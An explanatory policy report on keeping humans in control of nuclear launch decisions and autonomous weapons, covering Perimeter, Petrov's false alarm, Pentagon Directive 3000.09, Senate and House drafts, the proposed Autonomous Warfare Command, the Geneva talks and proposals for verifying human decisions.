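| Switch the system on in a crisis | Senior leaders |
| Look for the light, tremors, pressure and radiation of nuclear explosions | Sensors and software |
| Check whether links to the General Staff still worked | Software |
| If there were explosions and no contact, pass launch authority to a deep bunker | Software |
| Decide whether to launch | A few duty officers in the bunker |
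| Radio launch orders to the surviving missiles from rockets flying overhead | Machines, without the missiles' own crews |

By these accounts, Soviet planners considered a version of Perimeter with nobody in the bunker and rejected it. The system therefore kept humans in the loop, but gave them little basis for judgement. The officers would have known that the sensors had detected explosions and that communications from Moscow had stopped. They could hardly have found out whether the war was already over, or whether an accident had caused both signals.

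Perimeter's one real advantage was that leaders had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning if they were sure that their forces would retaliate even after the leaders were dead. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) discusses how AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An automated threat can be more effective because an enemy cannot hope that fear will stop a machine from retaliating. That works only if the enemy knows about the machine, though, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter was still in service.

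### Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from new Soviet warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Less than four weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very bad.

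Petrov reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles and that he did not fully trust such a new system. Ground radars had detected nothing, although missiles would have taken some minutes to come within their range. He said he had been far from certain that the alarm was false. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

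Petrov's job was to report, and his superiors would have decided what to do, so nobody can say that he alone prevented a war. But he asked whether the system's output made sense, which the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had not learned to do.

The odds also favored his judgment that the alarm was false. Suppose that a real attack comes on one night in 100,000 and a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Then 99% of alarms are false, even if the system never misses an attack. A Patriot crew might still be right to fire at a track that is probably false, because waiting could kill more people than a mistake. With nuclear retaliation, a mistake could do more harm than waiting, because a mistaken launch could kill millions, while a country with missiles on hidden submarines can still retaliate after an attack. Dumbacher notes that American policy allows the president to "ride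 out" a strike for this reason, though a real one would be catastrophic.

Petrov's main argument, that a real attack would be large, would have led officers to believe a false alarm in November 1979, when American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Officers instead checked the satellites and radars directly, and these showed no missiles. Separate sensors are a better safeguard than one officer's intuition, provided they do not share the same fault.

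### Decisions that rest on machine-made warnings

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that American warning systems are still only partly automated and that people interpret what they detect. AI could make these systems more accurate. Software that compares a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, or that recognises a failing sensor, might have spared Petrov from having to decide whether the alarm was real. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks.

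But there has never been a nuclear missile attack to learn from. Dumbacher calls the lack of good training data a notable challenge and considers false information entering the command system the main nuclear risk from AI. A model trained on test launches and simulations might well handle common false alarms better than people do but still fail on one that nobody had thought to simulate. Agahi adds that judging whether a launch is a threat requires political and military context, which the software may lack.

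A president might personally decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but base that decision on a warning that no human had really checked. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative questions whether this would count as meaningful human control, especially if AI also shortened the time available. It recommends regular independent reviews of everything that could cause an accidental or unauthorised launch, now including AI. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could also overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis. Automation bias would make both problems worse.

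Even those who want more AI in nuclear planning tend not to recommend it for launch decisions. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) recommends using language models to study how a conflict might escalate, but expects the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions to outweigh the benefits.

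### Rules on AI and nuclear launch

Governments broadly agree that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements supporting this principle from seven nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) but none from Israel or North Korea. The seven have not agreed on definitions, and as of July 2026 the major nuclear powers were not discussing how to implement or enforce the principle.

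In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Dumbacher worked on that commitment while in government. The commitment has no means of verification, and it covers the decision but not the warnings that inform it.

American policy also covers the steps that inform a nuclear decision. Biden's national security rules of October 2024 prohibited removing a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's nuclear decisions, and no official could waive this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. The Trump administration repeated the commitment in May 2026, including the word "informing". If officials apply that word as written, a person has to be involved in assessing a warning as well as in acting on it. This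 is executive policy, so a president can change it.

In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. The section is a statement of policy and sets no penalty. The House of Representatives had approved a stronger measure, a ban on spending federal money to launch nuclear weapons with autonomous systems that lack meaningful human control, according to *Why Humans Not AI Should Control Nuclear Weapons* (2024) by FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group. The compromise between the two chambers left out the ban.

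President Trump and Xi have since reached their own understanding, though its content is unclear. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A nuclear strike is presumably a major operation, but Bessent's reported remarks did not mention nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

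A legal ban may come from the Senate. In June 2026 its Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act for fiscal 2027 that would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). On 23 July senators withdrew a motion to begin debating what appears to be this bill, the last action listed on the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

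The committee largely followed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill's ban applies to the defence secretary, so it may not cover a president who asks a chatbot what to do.

The committee's text also leaves the military free to use AI to choose nuclear targets. A president would have a few minutes to choose from options that others have prepared. If software had selected the targets, the president would be approving a list much as commanders approved the list that included the school in Minab, with even less time to question it.

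Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would close this gap. It would bar the Defense Department from using AI to select nuclear targets or to execute a launch or detonation. Her nuclear ban does not mention the decision to launch, which the committee's text covers. However, another part of her bill makes it policy that AI may not replace accountable human judgement on the use of force. Passing both bans would be safer than passing only one. Neither would prohibit AI in early warning, and a complete ban there would probably be a mistake, because simpler machines have produced many false alarms.

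### One person's decision

All these rules aim to ensure that a human decides whether to launch nuclear weapons, but none requires a second person to agree. A president could order a strike alone, against the advice of everyone present, and still comply with the rules.

President Harry Truman introduced sole authority at the end of the Second World War to limit what his generals could do, Dumbacher writes. It also suits retaliation, since a committee might not be able to meet and agree in under ten minutes. But 61% of Americans in a poll she cites are uncomfortable with it, and some members of Congress have proposed limits on a president's power to strike first, though few of their colleagues have signed on.

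The case for sharing the decision is much stronger for a first strike, because no missiles are in the air and there is time to consult. Dumbacher's main concern about restricting first use is that allies, who rely on American nuclear protection, might start to doubt it. Requiring a second person's approval would worry them less than a complete ban. That approval would have to come from somebody the president cannot dismiss, as in Yoon's case.

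### Which safeguards suit drones

The authentication used for nuclear launch orders would be easy to apply to automated weapons. A cheap chip can check that an order carries a valid digital signature, and an army could load the order before take-off, so jamming would not block it.

Coded locks like those on nuclear weapons would suit only some automated weapons. They would be useful for large armed machines, which an enemy might capture or a faction might seize, and could enforce a rule that such machines need outside approval to operate in the capital. They would work badly on small FPV drones, because soldiers often strap the explosive to the frame by hand and could replace a locked detonator with an unlocked one. Ukraine also uses so many of these drones that soldiers under fire would be tempted to give them all the same code. The US Air Force may have done this with its Minuteman nuclear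 missiles. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, said that for years it set their unlocking code to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch, but the Air Force denied it.

Two people could approve the release of a large group of drones and the area and hours in which the group may attack. Two separate headquarters could also vote on the release, as missile crews do. Requiring two people to approve every attack would be much harder, because every drone crew would need one more qualified person. Approvals would also become routine, whereas missile crews have never received a real launch order. A second copy of the same AI model could not replace the second person, because both copies would probably make the same mistake.

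The hardest safeguard to transfer is the rule that an American missile crew does nothing if it receives no message. Armies give drones autonomy so that they can carry on without a communications link, and in this respect drones resemble Perimeter more than a Minuteman missile. A drone could instead carry an authorisation that expires after 20 minutes or at the edge of a marked area, and it would then disarm itself and land. Some drones would fail to reach real targets as a result, and a commander losing a battle would want a longer limit.

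## American rules and United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

A drone that disarms itself when its permission expires would fit a rule the Pentagon already has. Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012, requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request an operator's input. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, and a Senate committee voted to put much of it into law. In November, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules.

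### One drone under Directive 3000.09

Suppose the US Army wants a winged drone that flies to a square ten kilometres on each side, searches it for up to 40 minutes and dives at any armoured vehicle its software recognises. Nobody approves the individual attacks. The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* would require the Army to take five steps.

1. It checks whether the directive applies. The directive covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, lethal or not, but leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon.
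2. It classifies the drone. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. This drone may attack any armoured vehicle it finds, so it is autonomous.
3. It looks for an exemption, and finds none that fits.
4. Before formal development, it needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer.
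5. Before giving the drone to troops, it needs approval again. The under secretary for acquisition now takes the research chief's place.

The reviewers check different things each time.

| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows for it | Demonstrations show that the controls, training and tactics allow for it |
| Risk to bystanders | The design and planned use take account of it | Training and tactics allow troops to follow the law of war |
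| Failure and tampering | The design keeps both unlikely | Safeguards are in place, and somebody watches for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed the weapon, and engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

The directive's list is demanding, but it sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum rate at which the drone may mistake a school bus for an armoured vehicle. The tests only have to meet a standard that suits the likely consequences of a mistake, and the three reviewers decide whether they do.

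Whether a weapon needs senior review depends partly on its classification. A drone built only to chase one column of tanks, which an operator had selected on a screen before the link failed, would be semi-autonomous and would need no senior review. The guidance that steers many Ukrainian drones through their last kilometre would probably fall into this category. The Army could not avoid review just by promising to use its drone that way, because a semi-autonomous weapon must have no mode in which it is meant to choose its own targets. But the branch that wants the weapon is the first to judge which category it belongs to. It must document that judgement, and a working group of officials will advise on it if asked.

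Three other kinds of weapon are exempt. Two are operator-supervised defences that fire at equipment rather than people. One protects bases and crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, and the other protects uncrewed vehicles that are already deployed. The third kind uses non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Patriot's automatic mode against missiles seems clearly exempt, although some of the best-documented mistakes happened in that mode. The exemption makes sense if speed is the only concern, but the 2003 shootdowns came from bad criteria, poor training and a misunderstood order, which a review before fielding might have caught. Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and legal review, and commanders need approval to use them for other purposes.

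### A waiver and a short record

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if any one of the reviewing officials asks. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls this a significant loophole. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review would still apply, so the Army could not use the waiver to send an untested drone to war. But the waiver lets one official's judgement replace that of three, most likely during a war, when commanders want new weapons soonest.

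Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how well the review works, or whether it has ever happened. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) points out that this meant either that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review or that every such weapon had received a waiver. The Pentagon did not clarify this when DefenseScoop (2023) repeatedly asked about reviews under the new version. An enemy would learn little from a count of reviews, refusals and waivers, and Congress could ask for one every year.

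The directive also requires a new review if the drone's software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. In Ukraine, engineers change software and radios continually to keep up with jamming. Adding trucks to the list of targets would surely count as substantial, since civilians drive trucks, but a faster search routine might not. Many small updates fall between these two, and a series of them could change a drone a great deal without any single one triggering a review.

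### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version explains what level is appropriate, an omission the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic has criticized.

Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In June 2026 one official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). But the directive sets out how to get approval for weapons that choose and attack targets without further human action. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the 2012 version does not ban autonomous weapons or contain the phrase "human in the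 loop". The phrase does not appear in the 2023 version either.

In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should stop using the phrase "in the loop" because anyone can put a person in the loop by redefining the process. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. The same problem arises with the Air Force's planned uncrewed jets, which would fly alongside a human pilot who gives them orders. The pilot might seem to be in the loop, but a former NATO secretary general has described a person who gives only the first order as out of the loop.

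DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no minimum quality for the person's involvement and encourages officials to add a person at the end instead of looking at earlier decisions. DiNapoli proposes meaningful human control as the standard for choosing and attacking targets, and argues that American practice already amounts to this in a disjointed way. That may be too generous, because the directive's requirements for training, clear displays and ways to switch a weapon off resemble parts of meaningful human control but do not require a person to know why a particular vehicle has become a target.

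There is also a reasonable case for a flexible standard, because a ship under missile attack and a drone over a city need different amounts of human involvement, so no fixed level would suit both. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that his team wrote the directive to adapt to new technology. But there is no record of the level that officials consider appropriate for each weapon. For the Army's drone, they might require a person to choose the search area from images less than an hour old, confirm that no civilians are sheltering there, and set the time limit. An investigator could then check whether the commander had done these things.

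### A rewrite in 90 days

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The deadline fell on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it or what it changed.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that a hasty rewrite could weaken testing and lead to more attacks on American troops and on civilians in countries that host them. Those countries might then close their bases or airspace to US forces, and an enemy who knew this could trick a badly tested weapon into hitting the wrong people. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this possibility, and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare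 Group had anyone working on civilian harm.

This argument is more practical than most in the debate because it gives even a commander who cares only about winning a reason to test thoroughly. Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. They have strong reasons to avoid shooting down their own aircraft, but those reasons are not always enough, since the Army went into Iraq in 2003 despite Hawley's warning about Patriot.

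In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. Changes to the definitions alone could weaken the directive. If "specific target group" were redefined to include every tank of one model in a given area, a drone much like the Army's would count as semi-autonomous and no longer need senior review, even though it would behave as before.

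### What the Senate committee approved

A directive is easy to change because it is only Pentagon policy. The draft defence act for fiscal 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June, would turn the directive's review process into law. As the Arms Control Association describes it, the draft keeps the phrase about appropriate human judgement but adds detail. Weapons would have to:

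- allow human operators to supervise them
- include a way to intervene or stop them
- have fail-safes that let a person take manual control
- send their controllers enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- comply with international law and the rules of engagement.

The Army's drone would have trouble meeting some of these requirements. A timer can end its search, but nobody can take manual control of it once the enemy has jammed its link. If a court or inspector read the fail-safe requirement strictly, the drone could not be used for its main military purpose. The Pentagon would probably argue that control until the link fails is enough. Congress could settle this by stating what a weapon must do when it loses contact, such as stop searching for new targets or continue only inside a boundary that a commander has set.

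Keeping records is also difficult because this kind of drone destroys itself along with its target. The Army could store the software version, target list, boundaries and name of the commander at launch, and the drone could transmit images for as long as it had a link. These records would show who released the drone and with what settings. They might not explain why the software mistook a tractor for a tank, because a trained recogniser produces a score without explaining it.

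The draft would also create a store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be its most useful provision. With such a store, the Patriot crews in Kuwait in 2003 could have received the warning from Jordan about false missile tracks. It would help only if units reported their own near misses, which is more likely if reports do not automatically lead to punishment. According to NOTUS, the Pentagon would have to report incidents and details of its AI safety testing to Congress.

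Under the draft, the Pentagon's operational testing office would have to ensure that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts. Yet the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The armed services run many of the tests themselves, so testing would not necessarily fall by the same amount, but fewer outsiders would check their plans and results.

Showing that an error is rare takes many trials. To be 95% confident that the drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for an armoured one less than once in 1,000 encounters, testers need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a mistake, because a drone with an error rate of exactly one in 1,000 would pass that test only 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). A run of 1,000 encounters without a mistake would show, with the same confidence, only that the rate was below about one in 330. The result would also hold only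 for conditions like those in the test, so testers might need more trials for snow, smoke, a new camera or a software update.

The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these weapons and supported the spread of AI agents. It also included a proposal by a Republican and a Democrat to study whether AI is eroding soldiers' essential skills, which matters for any rule that relies on a person taking over. In its shorter draft, the House committee tells the Pentagon to update its own policy with many of the same issues in mind and leaves more decisions to the department.

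The final act could keep the Senate's requirements, replace them with the House's instruction, or drop both. If Congress leaves the matter to the directive, a defence secretary could remove any of these safeguards without a vote. On 30 November Pentagon officials were still planning for the possibility that Congress would not authorise the new command for autonomous weapons that the Senate draft would create.

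### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Combatant commands direct American forces in a region, such as the Middle East, or for a function, such as special operations. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service would also create its own branch of the command.

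The Autonomous Warfare Command is meant to bring scattered drone programs together under one four-star officer. Its planning team is called Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which English longbowmen helped defeat a larger French army. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo dated 30 November that gives the timetable, and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

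| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send instructions to the armed forces, including on careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress about powers to buy equipment and act somewhat like a separate service |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a nominee for commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin operating |

Creating the command requires legislation, according to Vincent, but the memo's signatories wrote that if Congress passes none, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The word "available" limits this to powers the secretary already has, and excludes those that only Congress can grant. The existing powers are perhaps enough to put current drone offices, contracts and training under one officer. If most of the command were working before Congress voted, members would find it harder to change its design, because rejecting it would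 mean taking apart an organisation with staff, contracts and a commander.

The Senate draft describes a robotics command that would train forces, develop doctrine and employ its systems "through other combatant commands". A commander in the Middle East or the Pacific would decide how to use the drones, while the new command prepared them. If the new command could also run operations on its own, one officer would choose the drones, write the rules for using them and order the attacks. That would make decisions faster and responsibility clearer, but it would remove disagreements between offices that can expose bad assumptions. It would also put a large automated force under one headquarters, which Forethought's work on coups gives reason to avoid.

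Directive 3000.09 makes the armed services and Special Operations Command responsible for testing their autonomous weapons and submitting them for review. Other combatant commands mainly have duties related to how the weapons are used. If the new command gains the power to develop or buy weapons, the directive should be amended to require it to submit them to reviewers who do not report to its commander.

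### The talks in Geneva

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to begin developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

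Many governments favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning those that are designed to attack people or whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict or explain. Its proposal would limit the kinds of target, area, duration and number of attacks for other autonomous weapons, and would require a person to supervise them and be able to step in. In 2022 France, Germany and several other European states proposed a looser version that would outlaw weapons operating completely outside human control.

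Under the Red Cross's rules, the Army's drone might be legal in empty desert but not in a town. Its weak point would again be supervision after the link fails. An attack like the one reported near Chasiv Yar, in which drones hunted soldiers, would be illegal anywhere. The rules distinguish clearly between vehicles and people, but a technician could turn a drone that hunts trucks into one that hunts soldiers by changing a setting, because ordinary object-recognition programs already include a category for people.

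The major military powers disagree about how far to go:

- **The United States** proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. This would keep its forces free to change policy, as Trump has just done with the directive.
- **Russia** has resisted binding rules and argues that existing law is enough.
- **China** said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its definition included the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started. Few armies would want a weapon like that, so such a ban would cost China very little.
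- **Supporters of a treaty** include Austria, Brazil and Chile, which proposed negotiating one in 2018.

Most other governments want the talks to continue. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to three for further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. But the Geneva convention works by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all the others accept.

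Supporters could leave the Geneva talks and write their own treaty, as governments did with the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. They would get stronger rules sooner, but probably without the United States, Russia or China. Members may then leave the treaty if a threatening neighbour stays out. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, began leaving the mine treaty in 2025, partly because Russia had never joined. Governments under the same threat would be just as reluctant to give up drones that keep working when an enemy jams them.

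### Proving that a person decided

Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify, because a drone that a person controls can look identical to one that chooses its own targets. Inspectors could read the software, but armies are unlikely to let foreigners study their targeting code, and a technician could install a different version the next day. Examining wreckage helps only a little in telling the two apart, as with the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia.

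In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, both critics of autonomous weapons, suggested keeping tamper-proof records of attacks. In outline, it could work like this:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, who ordered the attack and when.
2. A computer turns the record into a *hash*, a short string of characters. Changing anything in the record would produce a different hash.
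3. The army sends the hash to an international body straight away but keeps the record secret. Nobody can work out the record from the hash.
4. If inspectors later question an attack, the army shows them the record, and they check that it produces the same hash.

The army therefore cannot invent a record after a complaint. Inspectors could also choose attacks at random. If an army made 10,000 attacks in a month and 1% of the records showed no human decision, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such record (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

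The paperwork would be manageable even in a war fought with millions of drones, since Ukrainian units already upload videos of the hits they claim points for. Governments would worry more about what the records revealed. They could delay access for months, until the tactics had changed, or let a neutral body examine the files without passing them on.

The method has two large gaps. An army could leave an illegal attack out of the system, and inspectors would need wreckage or witnesses to find out. The army could also have a soldier click "approve" for every target the software proposes. The records would be genuine but would prove only that somebody had pressed a button. Timestamps could expose the worst cases, such as an operator who approved 50 targets in a minute, but they could not show whether an operator who took five minutes had understood the evidence.

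The convention's 1995 ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, yet armies seem largely to have kept to it. But they had other ways to disable an enemy and gave up little by agreeing. Jamming gives them a much stronger reason to cheat on a ban on autonomy. The records would be more useful for investigating a suspicious attack than for guaranteeing that no army kept a secret autonomous mode, but a treaty could still be worthwhile despite that limit.

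### What the public accepts

Public opinion supports a special rule for weapons like the Army's drone, but would allow governments to automate much else. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated the appropriateness of six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale.

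| Role of the AI | Without lethal force | With lethal force |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies possible targets for air strikes |
| Works with a human in the loop | Recommends evacuation routes during combat | Suggests ways to attack during combat |
| Acts autonomously | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

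Support was consistently higher for the non-lethal uses and fell as the AI became more autonomous. The last use was the least popular in every country. People who thought that machines should never make life-and-death decisions objected mainly to that use, and this belief influenced their views of the others much less. The best predictor of overall support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by a generally favourable attitude to military force.

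Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. They suggest that some respondents consider military AI a strategic necessity. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may well want their own army to have it if a rival does.

The six examples differ in more than lethality and autonomy. Evacuation routes help save lives, while disrupting communications is an attack, so some of the difference may reflect what people think of those tasks. The survey also left out countries at war, such as Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people might judge the same weapons differently.

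The survey's timing may matter even more, because the polling company Ipsos carried it out in January 2026, a month before American missiles hit the school in Minab. Respondents found the use of AI to identify targets for air strikes more acceptable than a machine that kills on its own. They may have imagined a careful analyst checking the software's suggestions, but officials have described the first day of the war with Iran differently.

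### Buying, supplying and building

Directive 3000.09 makes much the same distinction as the public does. It does not count a system that only proposes targets as a weapon, so Maven would not need a senior review under it. DiNapoli describes AI in target development as a gap in regulation. The Senate draft would partly close this gap by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate judgement. But NOTUS notes that the draft does not explain what that judgement would involve, and a planner who approves 1,000 targets in a day could claim to have exercised it.

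These rules apply even less to purchasing software. PACE, the program that signed orders for spare parts, was not a weapon and would have needed no approval under the directive, even if it had bought the computers that let drones recognise targets. That is mostly sensible, since three of the Pentagon's most senior officials should not have to review a purchase of headlamps. Other rules can cover such software. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, and guidelines for buying them, according to the Institute for Law & AI. An assessment could test whether a purchasing agent stays within its spending limit, but it would not determine who is responsible for an order or how many orders a person must check afterwards.

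An American version of Ukraine's points system would also fall outside the directive, because a list of values does not select individual targets or fire weapons. Yet the list can steer thousands of pilots towards one kind of target while humans remain in the loop. A rule written for weapons would not reveal a bad incentive, so a legislature that wanted some control over the incentives would have to require the government to publish or at least justify the values.

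American rules would exempt the ground robots that carry Ukraine's supplies because they are unarmed. If soldiers fitted one with a gun and software that chose targets, it would become an autonomous weapon and need review. The software that decides which unit receives supplies would still be exempt, regardless of how many soldiers depended on it.

The rules on war also leave out much domestic use of these weapons. The directive binds only the Defense Department, so a police force could buy an armed robot without following it. The Geneva convention covers armed conflicts but not riots and similar unrest, so it would not have applied to any machines used outside South Korea's parliament in 2024. Governments would need domestic laws to cover such uses.

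Neither the directive nor the main proposals in Geneva limit how many autonomous weapons a country may build. A state could follow every rule about targets, areas and supervision and still alarm its neighbours by making 20 million drones a year. Earlier treaties did limit numbers. In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to cap the total tonnage of their battleships, which were few, enormous and hard to hide. Drone production would be harder to monitor because the workshops are small and scattered, and the same parts go into civilian products. Limits on a part with few suppliers, such as the magnets in drone motors, would be easier to monitor, but China makes most of these magnets and would have to open its sales to inspection.
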